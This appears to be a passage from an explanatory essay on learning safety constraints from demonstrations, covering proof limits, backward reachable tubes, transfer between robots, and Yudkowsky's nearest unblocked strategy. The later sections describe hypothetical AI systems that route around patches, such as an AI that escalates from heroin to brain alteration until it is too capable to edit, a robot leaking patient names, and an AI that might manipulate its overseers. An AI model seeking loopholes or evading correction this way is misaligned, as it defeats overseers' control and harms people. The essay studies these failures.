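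A learner can also be wrong about what people wanted. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, give an example in which a learner knows that the demonstrator wanted a short path and that the obstacle is a box. It recovers the obstacle exactly from paths that go round it. If the learner also considers that the demonstrator might have wanted the longest path possible, a detour no longer needs an obstacle to explain it, and the learner cannot prove any position safe or unsafe. A different set of possible goals, with 20 unknown parameters instead of two, did not weaken the inference, because every goal in it favoured shorter paths. The inference weakens when the learner allows a goal under which people would have behaved the same without the rule.

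### The outer edge of a forbidden region

Chou and colleagues' 2018 paper also proves a limit on which places a learner can prove unsafe, even when the learner is right about people's abilities and goals. A place is provably unsafe if every constraint consistent with the data forbids it.

Suppose builders lay a strip of wet concrete 5 m wide across the hospital site, and the couriers walk round the end of it. A straight crossing would be shorter, so it must break a rule. The couriers take steps of at most 1 m, so one who crossed would leave four or five footprints in the strip. The detour shows that at least one of those footprints would have been in a forbidden place, but not which one.

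To prove that one particular spot is forbidden, the learner needs a shorter route on which only that spot is in doubt. A courier might cut the corner of the strip with a single step on the concrete, for example, and otherwise tread only where couriers have already walked. The steps just before and just after the doubtful one must then both be on safe ground, so the spot can be at most one step from the edge. The theorem states this for any unsafe region A and any largest step Δx:

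places the learner can prove unsafe ⊆ { x in A : distance from x to the edge of A ≤ Δx }

In the 5 m strip, the learner can prove that ground is off limits only within 1 m of either edge. It cannot prove this for the 3 m in the middle, however many couriers it watches. If the couriers move continuously instead of in steps, it can prove this only at the edges themselves.

These are upper limits, and in practice the learner may prove much less. In one experiment that Chou and colleagues describe, the method could prove nothing along the long straight edges of an obstacle, because no shorter path had just one doubtful position there. On the concrete, it might prove little more than the corners. It proves even less if it assumes only that no small change would have improved the demonstrator's path. In a 2020 example from Chou and colleagues, an obstacle with no thickness, a line touching the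 middle of each path, was enough to explain the detours, and the method proved nothing.

The unproven middle hardly matters to people on foot, because nobody with a 1 m stride can reach it without first stepping in the outer metre. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, prove more generally that any trajectory that starts and ends on safe ground and enters the unsafe region must land in its outer shell, which is one step thick. A learner that had proved the whole shell unsafe could therefore keep every walker off the concrete.

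A blacklist of everything that the couriers' behaviour could prove forbidden would not keep a robot that can jump 1.5 m off the concrete. If the robot starts 10 cm before the strip and makes four jumps of 1.3 m, it lands 1.2 m, 2.5 m and 3.8 m into the concrete, ruining it in three places, and then 10 cm beyond the far side. The blacklist would permit every jump because none of the landings is in the outer metre.

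### Three rules that fit every walk

Chou and colleagues use a five-by-five grid, small enough to count every layout of safe and unsafe cells that fits the demonstrations. The unsafe cells form a U, and the demonstrator takes the shortest safe route, moving between neighbouring cells, including diagonally. Each of the 25 cells may be safe or unsafe, so the learner starts with 2²⁵ candidate layouts, or about 33.6 million. The table shows how many are left after each demonstration.

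| Demonstrations | Candidates left if the learner uses only the cells people visited | Candidates left if it also uses the shorter routes they passed up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The shorter routes would clearly be worth taking if they were safe. How much the learner can infer from the demonstrator not taking one depends on how many of its cells are in doubt. If five are in doubt, the learner can discard only the candidates in which all five are safe, which is one in 32. If only one is in doubt, it can discard half.

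The figure of 256 is 2⁸, so the four walks left eight cells unvisited. Six of these are unsafe in all three surviving candidates. The candidates differ over the other two, at least one of which must be unsafe. A fifth walk would not help, because no task has a shorter route that passes through just one of the two. Both cells really are part of the U and lie within one step of its edge, so the shell theorem does not rule out proving them unsafe. The learner cannot prove this here because the demonstrator cares only about distance.

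The learner also cannot prove from these data alone that an unvisited cell is safe, because a constraint that forbids every unvisited cell always fits the data. In this grid, that constraint happens to be the true one, since the four walks covered every safe cell.

A learner can at least identify the places that its demonstrations don't prove safe or unsafe. The methods in the 2019 and 2020 papers search for a constraint that fits the demonstrations and makes a given place safe, then for one that fits them and makes it unsafe. If only one search succeeds, the place is proven to be what that search assumed. If both succeed, the place is labelled "unsure". Chou and colleagues suggest that a robot should plan within the proven-safe region if it can. If that region is too small to contain a route, the robot can also enter "unsure" places while avoiding everything proven unsafe, which ensures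 only that its plan isn't definitely unsafe.

### Filling the gap with assumptions

One may object that this standard of proof is unnecessary. If the outer metre of a strip is wet concrete, the middle probably is too. Chou and colleagues make a similar assumption by preferring candidates in which neighbouring cells have the same status. With this smoothness assumption, one version of their method recovered a U-shaped region without error. The same preference would probably mark the middle of the strip as forbidden and stop the jumping robot.

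Chou and colleagues point out that the versions that make such assumptions no longer guarantee that every place marked unsafe is unsafe. Assuming smoothness also requires defining which places are neighbours. A drone 30 m above the flower bed is close to it on a map but far from it in the air, so the designer has to choose which distance to use.

The 2019 method can prove more places unsafe if it assumes that the unsafe region is a box with unknown sides. If two points are in the box, everything in the smaller box between them is also unsafe, even places that no shorter route touched. From two demonstrations, the method recovered the exact limits on how fast a simulated four-rotor drone could turn about each of three axes. From seven, it recovered almost exactly a box of limits on the position and tilt of a robot arm's hand. The researchers chose the demonstrations in these tests to be informative.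 In another version of the U-shaped test with random demonstrations, the method needed more of them but still learned the constraint.

If the assumed shape is right, every place the method proves safe or unsafe really is so. If the shape is too simple, this guarantee fails. One U-shaped region needed three boxes, but after two demonstrations the learner was still fitting two, and they covered some safe ground. The designer can restore the guarantee by allowing more boxes than the region could need, but then the learner may prove very little. A safe upper limit on the number of boxes cannot be determined from the data alone because, as Chou and colleagues explain, the demonstrations may never reach some part of the constraint. The ward, for example, would need a second box in a place that no courier had any reason to enter.

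A box around the flower bed also needs a height. The couriers all walked at ground level, so a box that ends at knee height fits their behaviour as well as one that reaches the clouds. Only the lower box would allow the drone to fly over the bed.

The most promising way to extend a learned prohibition to places where nobody went is to base it on a relevant feature that those places share with the ones demonstrated. In a 2018 test, a wheeled robot had to cross hilly ground without slipping, and the true rule was to stay off slopes of 0.05 or more. Chou and colleagues gave the learner a map of the slopes and had it infer a constraint on slope instead of position. From one demonstration, it found the exact threshold, which applied to every hillside on the map, including those far from the demonstrated path.

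However, the researchers supplied that feature, and the robot that would use the rule had the same wheels as the demonstrator. A drone that followed the rule would not fly over a steep hill, even though it cannot slip there. A top-heavy cart might tip over on a slope of 0.04, which the rule permits. The feature applies to both machines, but the threshold may be wrong for either.

Instead of choosing one constraint, a learner can keep every constraint that fits and give each a probability. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, do this with a simple rule:

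belief in θ = p(θ) / (total prior probability of all constraints that fit), if θ fits the demonstrations, and 0 otherwise

Here θ is a possible constraint and p(θ) is the probability the designer assigned to it beforehand. The rule removes constraints that don't fit the demonstrations and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. Suppose the designer thought a ban on drones was three times as likely as no ban, and both fit what the couriers did. After a month of demonstrations, the learner still assigns the ban three times the probability of no ban, and that ratio comes entirely from the designer.

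These beliefs can still be useful. Chou and colleagues have the robot look for a plan that is safe with at least a chosen probability, then revise its beliefs as it detects constraints. They argue that a robot required to satisfy every possible constraint, such as an arm in a cluttered home, would often find no plan at all. A robot that can sense a wall will soon correct a wrong belief about it, but its sensors can't detect a rule against flying near a helipad, so it may learn of that rule only when somebody complains.

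### A guarantee for new tasks

Kim and colleagues extend their single-task guarantee to tasks that the learner has not seen. They assume that tasks arrive at random from a fixed distribution, such as the mix of errands that the hospital hands out. The learner sees expert behaviour on K of these tasks, where K must satisfy:

K ≥ constant × log(|F| / δ) × (2T)² / ε²

|F| is the number of candidate constraints, which must include the true one, T is the number of steps in a task, ε is the error the designer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance of drawing a misleading sample of tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, and after enough training, some constraint that the algorithm tried will then work well on new tasks from the same distribution. On average, a policy that follows it breaks the true constraint at most slightly more than the experts do and earns at most slightly less reward.

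The proof relies on random sampling, as an opinion poll does. For each candidate constraint, the learner measures how much more its own policy violates that constraint than the expert does, and averages this over the tasks it has seen. With a large enough random sample, the average is close to its true value. The number of tasks, K, depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates because the sample could be unrepresentative for any one of them. Squaring the number of candidates less than doubles K, but halving the error ε takes four times as many tasks.

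The guarantee applies only if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, just as a poll describes only the population it sampled. Even then, it covers only the average number of violations. If one errand in 200 runs between two offices on opposite sides of the ward, a robot could drive through the ward on all of those errands and add only 0.005 violations per errand to the average. If the hospital then moved the pharmacy so that every errand crossed the ward, the average would rise to one violation per errand, even though the guarantee was correct for the old mix of errands.

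Kim and colleagues' maze experiment does not directly test the guarantee. The learner saw expert behaviour for all ten goals, so the results do not show how its constraint would have worked for a goal it had never seen.

The set of policies must stay the same, for a similar reason. The learner measures violations by the policy that earns the most reward under each constraint, and it picks that policy from a fixed set. When the robot gets a drone, the set grows and a different policy may earn the most reward. The averages then describe a policy that the robot no longer follows. If no policy in training ever flew, a true ban on flying added nothing to those averages, just as it added nothing to the couriers' expected cost. The cart raises another difficulty, because Kim and colleagues assume that actions have the same effects in every task.

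The designers could include the drone among the policy player's options from the start. The theorem would then cover the robot with its drone, because the couriers' behaviour would still be one of the options and the guarantee does not require it to be the best one. But the policy player would try flying because it is quick, and the couriers never flew, so the constraint player would forbid flights if the candidate constraints can single them out. The robot would then be about as safe as the couriers, but it would not use the drone even if the hospital had no objection.

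## When the agent's abilities differ from the demonstrator's

An agent can differ from its demonstrator even when it has no new actions. Suppose a computer learns from a driver who makes deliveries by van down a lane that ends at a wall, and then takes over a loaded lorry on the same route. The lorry has the same pedals but needs more room to stop, so a distance from the wall that was safe in the van may be too short.

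Control engineers describe such cases with two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, which here means the vehicle has hit the wall. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and the states from which a given agent can no longer avoid entering it. A van 5 m from the wall and heading for it at 20 m/s has not crashed yet, but nobody could stop it in time, so its state is in the tube.

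The failure set depends only on where the wall is, but the tube also depends on the brakes. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under idealised conditions, ICL recovers the demonstrator's tube. A constraint learned from the van would then depend on the van's brakes, even if the learner was given no information about them.

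### Why the driving looks the same under both rules

Their lemma compares two instructions to the same driver in the same van. One tells her to earn as much reward as she can without entering the failure set F. The other tells her to do so without entering the tube, BRT(F). The lemma states that the best policies are identical:

best policies that never enter F = best policies that never enter BRT(F)

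A driver who never hits the wall can never have been in the tube, because a crash is unavoidable from there. Staying out of the tube also guarantees that she never hits the wall, because the tube contains the failure set. Both instructions therefore permit exactly the same driving, and an observer cannot tell from her driving which one she is following.

The theorem then shows which set a particular learner ends up with. It assumes a soft-optimal expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness and so, as in the maximum entropy model, takes every permitted route at least occasionally. The learner starts with no constraint and trains its own policy on the same objective, so this policy sometimes enters every state, including the forbidden ones. The learner then trains a classifier to tell its own states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score:

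ĉ(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

Here ρ is how often each policy visits state s. The score is finite in every state the expert sometimes visits. It is infinite in the tube, because the learner's policy visits those states and the expert's never does. The states with infinite scores are exactly the tube, and the learner finds them in one round.

This requires exact optimisation, meaning that the learner must find the best policy, know the true visiting frequencies and be able to represent any function of the state. It then forbids every state that the expert never enters. This is the whitelist from the earlier sections, and it matches the tube only because a soft-optimal expert eventually enters every safe state. Real demonstrators miss some safe states, so a classifier trained on their data would probably also forbid harmless places such as the hospital gardens.

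The assumption is more realistic when experts demonstrate several tasks. Qadri and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the experts together visit all the safe states, provided that every task has the same states, dynamics and constraint.

This is compatible with Chou and colleagues' theorem about the wet concrete, even though the outer shell is smaller than the failure set and the tube is larger. The theorem covers only what the demonstrations prove, whereas Qadri and colleagues ask what one ideal classifier will output, assuming an expert who visits every safe state. Their classifier would mark the middle of the concrete, because an unconstrained policy would cross it and the couriers never do, so it would also stop the jumping robot.

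The lemma supports Chou and colleagues' caution about proof. If the demonstrations are consistent with either the failure set or the tube as the constraint, they cannot prove that anyone forbade the states in the tube but outside the failure set.

### Two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on two simulated cars that had to drive round a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. Each car coasts forward at a speed of 0.6. The agile car can raise or lower that speed by up to 1.5 and can turn at up to 1.5 radians per unit of time. For the less agile car, both limits are 0.7. A disturbance, such as wind, can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

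These numbers make the cars' tubes very different. If the agile car is facing the obstacle, it can back away at 0.9, faster than the strongest wind can push it (about 0.85, when the wind blows diagonally). The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so a strong wind may carry it into the obstacle from some distance away.

Qadri and colleagues first computed each car's true tube on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 combinations of position and heading. They then trained expert policies that were given the obstacle's location, collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, and ran Kim and colleagues' game for five rounds. The learned unsafe regions resembled the true tubes, and the less agile car's region was larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the experts rarely visited.

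This is good evidence that the effect persists when training is imperfect, but it comes from one small system in which the experts were trained policies. The lemma also applies less directly because of the wind. The tube includes every state from which the worst possible wind would force a crash, and a car in ordinary wind can pass through some of these states unharmed.

For the agile car, the tube is almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that this explains why researchers had thought ICL recovered the failure set, since many earlier experiments used agile systems.

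### Better and worse brakes

A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. If the van can brake at 8 m/s² and the learner has recovered its tube exactly, the learned rule requires a distance from the wall of at least v²/16 metres, or 25 m at 20 m/s.

| Vehicle | Braking | Distance needed to stop from 20 m/s | Distance the learned rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
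| Loaded lorry | 4 m/s² | 50 m | 25 m |
| Van | 8 m/s² | 25 m | 25 m |
| Sports car | 16 m/s² | 12.5 m | 25 m |

A safety filter that checks only whether the lorry's present state satisfies the rule lets it continue at 20 m/s until it is 25 m from the wall. The lorry then brakes as hard as it can and hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

A planner that models the lorry's brakes and applies the rule to every future state avoids this. If the lorry started braking at 25 m, it would violate the rule immediately afterwards, so the planner rejects that plan. The latest plan that works starts braking at 50 m, the distance the lorry needs.

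Qadri and colleagues predict that such a planner will be too cautious if it uses a constraint from a moderately agile demonstrator on a less agile agent. They did not test this by experiment, and their argument shows only that the planner avoids at least the agent's own tube. It avoids nothing more in the lorry's case, or in any other case where the demonstrator could have done everything the agent can do. If the lorry can stay safe from some state, the van could have followed the same path, so no state on that path is in the van's tube.

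For the sports car, by contrast, the rule is too strict. At 12.5 m from the wall the car could stop from 20 m/s, but the rule limits it to about 14 m/s. If it starts 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s, no plan satisfies the rule, even though the car could stop 7.5 m short of the wall. Better planning does not help, because the rule itself forbids states that are safe for this car.

This counts against the claim that greater capability always makes a learned constraint ineffective. The constraint may be stricter than necessary for an agent with more control over the same situation.

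However, the sports car may also have a higher top speed than the van, and then its better brakes may not prevent a crash. Suppose the training data included no speeds above 20 m/s, and the learner's neural network requires 25 m at every higher speed. At 40 m/s the sports car needs 50 m, so it could obey the rule and still crash. If the network had instead extended the formula v²/16 to higher speeds, it would have required 100 m, twice what the car needs. Qadri and colleagues' analysis does not cover this case because it gives all the agents the same states and varies only how strongly they can steer and brake.

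A rule learned from a demonstrator who could stop instantly would transfer best to other agents. Her tube, the set of states from which she can't avoid failure, would contain only the failures themselves, such as hitting a wall. Any other agent could then plan around the wall, allowing for its own stopping distance. People are often less agile than the machines that learn from them, so their caution is likely to include allowances that a machine doesn't need.

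Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, learning a separate constraint from each of several systems and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. With demonstrations from the lorry, the van and the sports car, the combined rule would require a distance of 12.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and adding vehicles with better brakes would shorten that distance. One weakness is that the combined rule permits a state if any one of the learned constraints permits it, even by mistake.

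### Moving a constraint to another robot

The tube result qualifies the claim by Liu and colleagues that learned constraints generalise across environments. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies when an inferred constraint still leads to nearly optimal behaviour in a new environment. Experiments with altered robots have nevertheless had some success, largely because the researchers carefully chose the constraint's inputs.

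Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Moving backwards was easier for it, but the true rule barred it from going more than 3 units behind the start. They then gave the learned constraint to an Ant with two legs disabled, and to a simpler robot called Point, which earned reward for driving in a circle 10 units from the start. About 40 per cent of that circle lay in the forbidden area, so the constraint conflicted with Point's reward. Both robots learned to respect the constraint and performed about as well as an expert.

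The Ant's state consists of 113 numbers, many of which describe its body and have no equivalent in Point. For the transfer to Point, the researchers therefore retrained the constraint on only the x and y coordinates. This worked because the true rule was a line on the ground that applied to every robot. The result does not show that a constraint would transfer if the right limit depended on the body, as it does for braking.

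Removing inputs from the classifier can also help to separate the constraint imposed by the wall from the limits of the van's brakes. If van drivers sometimes stop right at the wall, they pass through every position in front of it, though only at low speed when they are close. A classifier given only position then marks only the wall, whereas one also given speed marks the tube. Without speed as an input, the constraint cannot store a different stopping distance for each speed. The agent driving the lorry then has to learn how early to brake, preferably in a simulator.

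Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, tested a larger change of body by transferring a cost function from Point to Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot. They learned the cost from the readings of the robot's distance sensors, which detect goals, boundaries and obstacles, and left out its acceleration and velocity. They then trained Doggo from scratch with the learned cost fixed and compared it with a Doggo trained on the true cost.

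| Task and measure | Doggo with the true cost | Doggo with the transferred cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circle: reward | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle: steps that broke the rule | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal: reward | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal: cost, with a limit of 40 | 40.86 | 37.31 |

Doggo broke the rule less often in the Circle task but earned about a quarter less reward there. In the Goal task, it earned about a sixth less reward, and the difference in how often it broke the rule was too small to conclude much from three training runs. The extra caution in the Circle task may come from the learning method. An evaluator labelled a whole run unsafe if any step in it was unsafe, so some harmless steps were labelled unsafe too.

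Chirra and colleagues learned this cost from feedback instead of demonstrations. Point tried things out, and a script with access to the true cost labelled the results. Such feedback can cover states that no careful demonstrator would enter, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ICL. Chirra and colleagues mention differences between human and robot bodies as a reason expert demonstrations may be hard to obtain.

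Leaving out speed would be a mistake if the rule were a speed limit. In one test in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the learner has to discover from 78 inputs that the robot's velocity matters, and then find the right threshold. A designer who removed velocity because it seemed to be a detail of the robot's body would make that rule impossible to learn. So the designer has to know which inputs the rule depends on before removing any, which is part of what the learner was supposed to find out.

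Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to remove the task from the constraint instead of the body. They first infer a total reward r that explains the demonstrations, then split it into two parts:

r = r_task + r_constraint

The method attributes as much of the behaviour as it can to the task and the rest to the constraint. This requires the researchers to choose by hand which features the task reward may use. In a simulated tray-carrying test, the reward could use only the positions of the tray and the goal, so the learner had to attribute everything else to the constraint, including the care taken to keep the object from tilting more than 15 degrees.

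Jang and colleagues' method learned a constraint from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then applied it to objects of other shapes with success rates of up to 89.1 per cent. Anwar and colleagues' method did about as well as several others when the start and goal positions were familiar, but its success fell sharply with new objects. Jang and colleagues conclude that its constraints still contained parts of the original task. They also ran their own method on a real robot arm, which learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar and then carried a T-shaped object without large tilts.

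A new object changes how the tray and its load move, so this is a modest test of new dynamics. But Jang and colleagues varied objects, goals and walls, and did not transfer a constraint to a different robot body. Their method also sets the constraint's limit at the highest cost of any demonstrated step, so that every demonstrated step counts as permitted. If the demonstrator was unusually careful throughout, the new robot has to be equally careful.

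### Separating the meaning of a rule from the body that follows it

A cleaner approach would be to learn what counts as harm once and then calculate, for each machine, how to avoid it. The equation for the tube already separates these two tasks:

V(s) = min{ h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Here h(s) measures how far state s is from failure and is negative once failure has happened. The function f gives the next state after action a. V(s) is the closest the agent will come to failure if it acts as well as possible from s onward, so the tube is the set of states where V is negative. The van and the lorry have the same h because the wall is in the same place, but they have different f and therefore different V.

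*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a single network to estimate V for several robots. The network takes as input the position, orientation and velocity of each part of the robot's arms. This detail matters because two arms can make the same hand movement while their elbows swing in different directions. The network checks each action the robot's planner proposes. If it predicts that the action leads to unavoidable failure, a safety policy chooses other joint movements.

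The tests used five simulated two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls. The researchers placed a drinks carton in the way and hid it from the planner, then trained the filter on four robots and tested it on the fifth. Without the filter, the robots hit the carton in 64.1 per cent of trials. With the filter, the collision rate averaged 39.8 per cent for robots in the training set and 49.8 per cent for the robot left out.

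In the hardest test, the filter was trained only on robots with six joints in each arm and then used on one with seven. It reduced that robot's collision rate from 66.0 to 60.4 per cent. Three simplified versions of the network, which lacked some of the information about the robot's motion or its spatial relation to the scene, led to more collisions than using no filter. On another robot, the Piper, even the full version raised the collision rate, from 51.6 to 56.0 per cent. Some of what the filter learned about safety evidently carries over between bodies, but Tabbara and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and half of the trials on unfamiliar robots still ended in a collision.

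Other researchers prefer not to share this part. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a system that shares its representation of the world and its predictions between robots, but gives its safety module exact specifications of each robot's stopping distance, physical size, joint limits and steepest safe slope. The lorry would then have its own braking figure from the start. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) likewise suggests that a general caution about people or fragile objects may transfer more easily than spatial limits, which engineers must work out again for each robot's shape, sensors, load and tools.

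None of these three works shows how to learn h from people's behaviour. Tabbara and colleagues defined h as the distance to the carton rather than learning it. Zhang and colleagues come closer to learning both parts, because CF-KKT fits a separate model of how the demonstrator moves. The KKT conditions contain one set of multipliers for those movements and another for the constraint. When a driver starts braking 25 m before the wall, the learner can attribute the early braking to how the van moves and only the final stop to the wall.

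This works best when the designer already knows the form of the rule, such as a limit on position that does not depend on speed. A rule of that form cannot reproduce the tube. When a neural network represents the constraint, Zhang and colleagues simplify the calculation by treating each recorded step separately. The multipliers then no longer properly link one moment to the next, and those links are needed to connect the early braking with the wall ahead. Separating the rule from the van's physical limits also depends on an accurate movement model. If the model overestimated the van's brakes, the learner would need another rule to explain why the driver braked so early.

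### Action channels that the features leave out

So far, the agents have had different bodies but have all acted in the same space. Point, Doggo and the seven-jointed arm all move around and bump into things, so a constraint on positions or distances can cover what they do. A new action channel may have effects that don't show up in positions or distances.

Suppose the hospital's delivery robot has a good constraint on its position and then gets a radio. It can now photograph parcel labels and send the pictures, which show patients' names, to an outside company that helps it to plan routes. The robot is on the path whether or not it transmits, so its position and the cost are the same. In symbols, if φ(s, a) stands for the features that the constraint reads, then:

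if φ(s, a) = φ(s, a′), then c(s, a) = c(s, a′)

The couriers could have revealed patients' names by reading the labels aloud, but they knew not to. A learner that recorded only where they walked would have missed this restraint, even after watching them every day. This problem differs from that of an action missing from the demonstrations because nobody could take it.

The method that made transfer possible also creates this gap. Anwar and colleagues point out that a constraint shared by two robots can depend only on the states and actions that both have. When they transferred the constraint from the Ant to Point, they rightly excluded the Ant's legs from its inputs. If Point had been able to send messages, the same procedure would have excluded those too, and the constraint would have permitted every message that left the robot's position unchanged.

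Adding the radio's signal as an input would not be enough. The couriers never transmitted anything, so, as with the drone, their behaviour would not determine the cost of any transmission.

A constraint covers new ways of causing harm more reliably if it is defined by the effect people were trying to avoid, as the rule about the distance between hot oil and the child is. A rule about who learns a patient's name would cover both speech and radio. But some effects are harder to observe than others. A robot can use a camera to measure the distance to a child, but it can't easily observe what a distant company has learned from a photograph.

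Even a rule about physical effects can miss some of the ways a robot could cause them. The measure h in *CrossSafe* is the distance from the carton to the robot or to anything the robot is holding. If a robot threw a bowl at the carton, h would no longer include the bowl once the gripper opened. The filter also can't keep the gripper closed, because the planner alone decides when to open it. This was reasonable in tests where the robots had to stack and place objects, but a robot that could throw accurately would need a measure that also included objects it had released.

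## Why a search tends to find the nearest permitted substitute

The robots in the *CrossSafe* tests had no reason to throw a bowl at the carton, so it hardly mattered that the filter would not have blocked this. A gap in a prohibition matters more when the action it permits is also the agent's best remaining way to reach its goal.

The hospital robot with the motorised cart can cross the ward in 2 minutes, while the path takes 6. If the staff notice and ban it from the ward's central corridor, it uses an aisle behind the beds, which takes 2.1 minutes. If they ban the aisle too, it goes through the treatment room, which takes 2.3. The robot picks the quickest permitted route each time. The routes most like the banned one are nearly as quick because they also cut through the middle of the building, and they disturb the patients for the same reason.

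Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, describes the general pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose an agent's best option is X, and its designers add a penalty P that they believe covers everything like X. The agent may then choose X′, the option most like X that does not trigger P.

The substitute may be harmless, as when the hospital keeps couriers off the flower bed and the next-best route is the path. But when the feature that makes an option score well also makes it harmful, its close substitutes tend to score well and be harmful too.

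### The heroin example and its premises

Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it gets better at planning, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers notice and add a penalty, so it considers cocaine instead. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it starts looking for a new one. They penalise it for drugging people by force, and it plans to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin to willing customers. After one more patch, it goes back to helping with the rubbish and seems safe. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, it has become too capable for the programmers to edit.

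The story is invented, and it generously assumes that the programmers catch every bad plan except the last before the AI carries it out. Its relevance to a given system depends on whether its premises hold for that system.

An agent looks for a substitute only if it chooses actions for their consequences, or otherwise searches for whatever scores highest. When X is blocked, such an agent still has its reason for choosing X, and the permitted substitute X′ serves that reason almost as well. A robot that had only memorised the couriers' route, by contrast, would stop if somebody closed the path.

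The domain also has to contain many near-equivalents. Tic-tac-toe has only nine squares, so a designer who forbids the centre can check the other eight and see that none is a near-equivalent. Nobody can list every way of getting a parcel across a hospital, so a designer can't do the same check there.

Finally, the problem arises only if the designers cannot specify exactly what they value. No one could list all the good moves in chess, but a chess program with an exact definition of checkmate does not need a growing list of forbidden moves. Yudkowsky contrasts it with a crude early program that keeps throwing away its queen on the right edge of the board because of a flaw in how it judges positions. If its programmers forbid that move, it may throw away the queen on the left edge instead, because the flaw remains.

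Inverse constraint learning fits these premises fairly well, because it usually produces a policy that maximises reward in a rich domain, within a limit the designers could not write down.

A similar cycle of patching happens during training. In Kim and colleagues' game, the policy player looks for a new best option each time the constraint player changes the constraint. It is much better to run this cycle in training than in a working hospital, because nobody gets hurt and the designers can run as many rounds as they like. But training covers only the options the simulator offers. If the robot gets a drone after training, the search starts again in the real hospital, without a constraint player to respond.

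### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the concern was basically sensible, but he took it as an argument against one way of building AI, in which a system maximises an explicit, directly defined goal with penalties for the bad outcomes its designers foresee. He thought such a system would fail for many reasons, including the nearest unblocked strategy. He expected reasonable engineers to explore other designs instead of patching this one, and doubted that anyone would ever build it.

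Yudkowsky suspected that his real disagreement with Christiano was over whether advanced agents would maximise anything over a rich space. He thought they would. Christiano's alternative was an agent that does what it expects an overseer to approve of, instead of whatever best serves a fixed goal. Yudkowsky bet that a more detailed design for such an agent would turn out to contain the same kind of search. He also said he would edit the article to make clear that the problem arises from maximising over a rich domain when nobody can code the values precisely.

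Neither of them defended combining a known reward with a learned constraint, as most ICL methods do. Christiano regarded "do X but not Y" as another rough proxy for what people care about. One could answer that a learned Y is less arbitrary than a hastily added penalty because it reflects how people behave, but that helps only if the learner extends Y to new cases as those people would.

The post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses whether an AI, given enough patches as examples of what people forbid, could infer very different restrictions, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. The post leaves this open and raises the concern that the AI might instead learn to manipulate the human.

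A comment under the post gives a real example of repeated patching. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and several times, after a rule change blocked one of its strategies, it found a similar one. A wargame defines winning exactly, so Eurisko was working correctly, but the organisers presumably wanted something that their rules did not capture.

### The loophole principle

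Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, states the idea more broadly in *Human Compatible* (2019) and calls it the loophole principle. If a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it from doing that thing or something effectively equivalent. He compares this to tax law, where governments have long been closing loopholes and companies with enough money at stake keep finding new ones. Russell would prefer a machine that wants to comply, like a taxpayer who wants to pay.

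He offers this as a generalisation from experience, and it concerns written prohibitions. A learned prohibition could be wider than anything its designers would have thought to write. It could also be narrower, in which case the incentive would have the same effect as in tax law.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this general tendency. The paper models the world as a set of L attributes that people care about, where more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designers give a robot a goal that mentions only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal.

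One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. People care about its advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Their utility U is the sum of the four, and a limit on the squares represents finite attention and space:

U = A + B + C + D, subject to A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The goal mentions only A and B, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible course. Its starting values were chosen for easy arithmetic, and no attribute can fall below 0.

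| Stage | A | B | C | D | Score on the goal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score on the goal rises throughout, but utility rises only at first, because the system began with too little revenue and engagement, and then falls below where it started. Someone who checked only partway through would have concluded that the goal was good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes that the goal could include.

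Their first theorem is that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and score higher. The argument holds for any optimisation algorithm that reaches the best possible score.

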